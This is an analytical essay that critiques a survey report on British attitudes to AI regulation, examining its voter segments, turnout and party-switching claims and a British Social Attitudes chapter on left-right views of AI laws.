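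The groups offer some evidence that lack of knowledge about AI isn't the only reason people want regulation. The Pragmatic Sceptics use AI as much as the Market Optimists do, and 94% of them want strong laws. They also score well on Stone's "AI Literacy Index". He describes it as a measure of "demonstrated understanding", but according to his methods section it averages people's own ratings of their familiarity with AI, so it measures confidence as much as knowledge.

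### Are supporters of regulation likelier to vote?

Stone claims that people who want stronger regulation are "more politically active, and more likely to vote" than those who prefer to leave it to industry. If so, the majority who want stronger regulation would carry more weight in an election than in a poll. His evidence is that 57% of Alarmed Populists and 53% of Pragmatic Sceptics had signed a petition in the past year, and about a quarter had contacted their MP, while 45% of Market Optimists and 53% of the Uncertain Middle had done nothing political.

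These figures compare groups that do not match the two sides of the argument. Most Market Optimists want strong laws. Based on the groups' sizes and answers, Market Optimists make up only about 39% of the people who would trust the companies. Together with the Uncertain Middle, they also make up about 23% of the people who want strong laws, the supposedly active side, although Stone presents both groups as inactive.

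He also measures activity differently for different groups. He reports that 45% of Market Optimists did nothing, which means 55% did something, but his 57% for the Alarmed Populists counts only those who signed a petition, which may not have been about AI. The true gap in activity between the two groups may be large, but these figures show only that it is at least 2 points. He gives no activity figures for the Disengaged Traditionalists, who supply about 26% of the support for strong laws, more than any other group.

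None of this is evidence about turnout, and Stone publishes no comparison of how likely the two sides are to vote. He could still be right, since older people vote more and worry more about AI. But in that case AI would not be their reason for voting, and a party that ignored it would not necessarily lose their votes.

His sample also has too few admitted non-voters to say much about people who don't vote. Only 17% said they had not voted in 2024, when about 40% of registered voters stayed at home. Some respondents must have misremembered or claimed a vote they never cast, and keen voters are probably more willing to answer long surveys.

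### Concern about AI and leaving Labour

The share of Stone's sample backing Labour fell from 33% in the 2024 election, as respondents recalled it, to 14% in December 2025. People who had left were more worried about AI than those who stayed:

| 2024 Labour voters | Concerned about AI | Excited about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Staying with Labour | 58% | 32% |
| Switching to Reform UK | 74% | 18% |
| Switching to the Greens | 79% | 13% |

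Stone sensibly says in the body of his report that anxiety about AI is "not the sole driver" of these changes, but in his summary he makes the much stronger claim that it "is reshaping the electoral map".

The association could easily arise without anyone changing their vote over AI. Ethnic minority respondents were more excited about AI than White British ones (30% against 17%) and also more likely to support Labour (about 25% against 16%). That difference alone would make Labour's remaining voters look keener on AI than its former voters. General pessimism could have a similar effect, because someone who thinks the country is run for the rich may well be both angry with the government and frightened of AI.

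Leaving Labour may also have made some voters more worried about AI. A woman who gave up on the party over her energy bills might then have less faith in ministers' ability to control AI, and so worry about it more. That is more plausible than her leaving over AI and then naming the cost of living as her most important issue.

Excluding the 17% who said they didn't vote, about 40% of the sample recalled voting Labour, but the party won 33.7% of the vote. The sample may have had too many Labour voters, or some people may have wrongly remembered voting for the winner. If some misremembered, then some of the voters Labour appears to have lost didn't vote for it in the first place.

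Stone also argues that worried voters who still think the state can act move to the Greens, while those who have given up on it move to Reform, but his own figures don't fit this well. The Pragmatic Sceptics and the Disengaged Traditionalists trust the government equally little, yet 40% of the Sceptics intend to vote Green and 40% of the Traditionalists Reform. The Alarmed Populists, who trust the government least, split almost evenly between the Greens (28%) and Reform (25%). Age seems a simpler explanation, since two-thirds of the Disengaged Traditionalists are over 55.

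To find out whether concern about AI changes how people vote, researchers would need to survey the same people repeatedly and see whether those who became more worried about AI later switched party more often than otherwise similar people. A cheaper method would be to show people two invented candidates who differ on several issues, vary the candidates' positions on AI at random, and measure how many votes each position wins or loses. Even a small effect could matter in a close seat.

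### Ethnicity, age and party

Stone publishes no full breakdown of support for the audit and halt powers by ethnicity, age or party. He does say that ethnic minority respondents were 10 to 14 points more "permissive" than White British ones on five of his six policy choices, including this one. If that means 10 to 14 points fewer chose the powers, roughly two-thirds of ethnic minority respondents still chose them. The difference fits their greater enthusiasm for AI. They also trust the government more, so distrust of the state is unlikely to explain why the rest did not choose the powers.

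He also reports that people in marginal seats were 3 points more in favour of the powers than people elsewhere. The survey included only about 400 people in marginal seats, so the difference could easily be due to chance. An MP defending a small majority has no reason to think local opinion on the powers differs from national opinion.

The only figures he publishes by age are on concern. About 63% of adults under 35 were more concerned than excited, compared with 58% of those aged 35 to 44 and 78% of those aged 55 and over. Women were 10 points more likely than men to be concerned. Concerned people are probably more likely to support the powers, but neither these figures nor younger adults' lean towards making developers responsible shows whether younger adults would support them.

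The closest party figures come from the choice between reining in billionaires and supporting the people who develop AI:

| Voters | Rein in billionaires | Support AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 90% | 6% |
| Labour | 62% | 31% |
| Reform UK | 55% | 34% |
| Conservative | 47% | 49% |

The parties' supporters would probably be closer together on audit and halt powers, because a Conservative can want a dangerous system switched off without objecting to billionaires. Among the Disengaged Traditionalists, 40% intend to vote Reform but only 10% did not choose strong laws, so most of the group's Reform voters must want them. The same reasoning applies to Green voters among the Pragmatic Sceptics, although the Greens and Reform agree on little else.

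### Left and right in British Social Attitudes

The best British evidence on political values comes from a chapter in the 42nd report of British Social Attitudes, NatCen's long-running series on public opinion. *How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, July 2025) analyses the random sample of adults that NatCen surveyed for the Ada Lovelace Institute in autumn 2024. It uses the question about what would make people more comfortable with AI, not the one about stopping harmful products.

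Sippy and colleagues placed people on two scales based on how much they agreed with a series of statements. The left-right scale covers economics, with statements such as that ordinary working people do not get their fair share of the nation's wealth. The libertarian-authoritarian scale covers crime, obedience and traditional values, with statements such as that people who break the law should get stiffer sentences. The researchers then compared the third of respondents at one end of each scale with the third at the other end, about 1,080 people in each third.

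| Would make people more comfortable with AI | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and regulations | 76% | 70% | 77% | 67% |
| Assurance from a government regulator | 58% | 55% | 58% | 54% |

The differences are small, though Sippy and colleagues overstate the agreement in their summary when they call support "equally high" on the right. The 6-point gap between left and right on laws is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remains after they allow for age, income, education, ethnicity and digital skills. But support on the right is still a large majority, at 70%. American conservatives, according to earlier research cited in the chapter, tend to see AI as risky and oppose regulating it. People on the British right are more positive about AI than people on the left, but most of them would find laws reassuring.

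Libertarians are keener on laws than authoritarians. The scale used to classify them doesn't really measure a preference for minimal state intervention, although Sippy and colleagues describe libertarians that way. Someone who opposes the death penalty and thinks schools put too much emphasis on obedience will score as a libertarian, and may be happy for the state to regulate companies.

Income and digital skills made more difference than politics to whether people ticked "laws and regulations". In the researchers' model, if 65% of people without basic digital skills ticked it, about 76% of otherwise similar people with those skills would do so. The difference for higher household income is about the same. If 72% of people at one point on the left-right scale ticked it, about 70% of otherwise similar people one point further right would do so.

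People with more money, skills or education were more likely to tick both laws and assurance from a regulator, but that doesn't necessarily mean that poorer people are more opposed to regulation. Those with more money, skills or education may have ticked more boxes in general. People on low incomes were also more worried about every use of AI in the survey, and some may have felt that no law would make them comfortable.

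Politics made more difference to what people thought of particular uses of AI. Sippy and colleagues subtracted each person's level of concern from the benefit they saw, giving a score from −3 to +3. For police facial recognition, the average was 0.8 on the left and 1.5 on the right. For software that assesses benefit claims, it was −0.6 on the left and 0.2 on the right. A regulator that halted either system would divide opinion between left and right, even though most people on both sides find regulation reassuring. But for large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the averages were 0.3 on the left and 0.4 on the right. The regulator proposed by the Commons committee would mostly deal with models of this kind, so its decisions might divide left and right much less.
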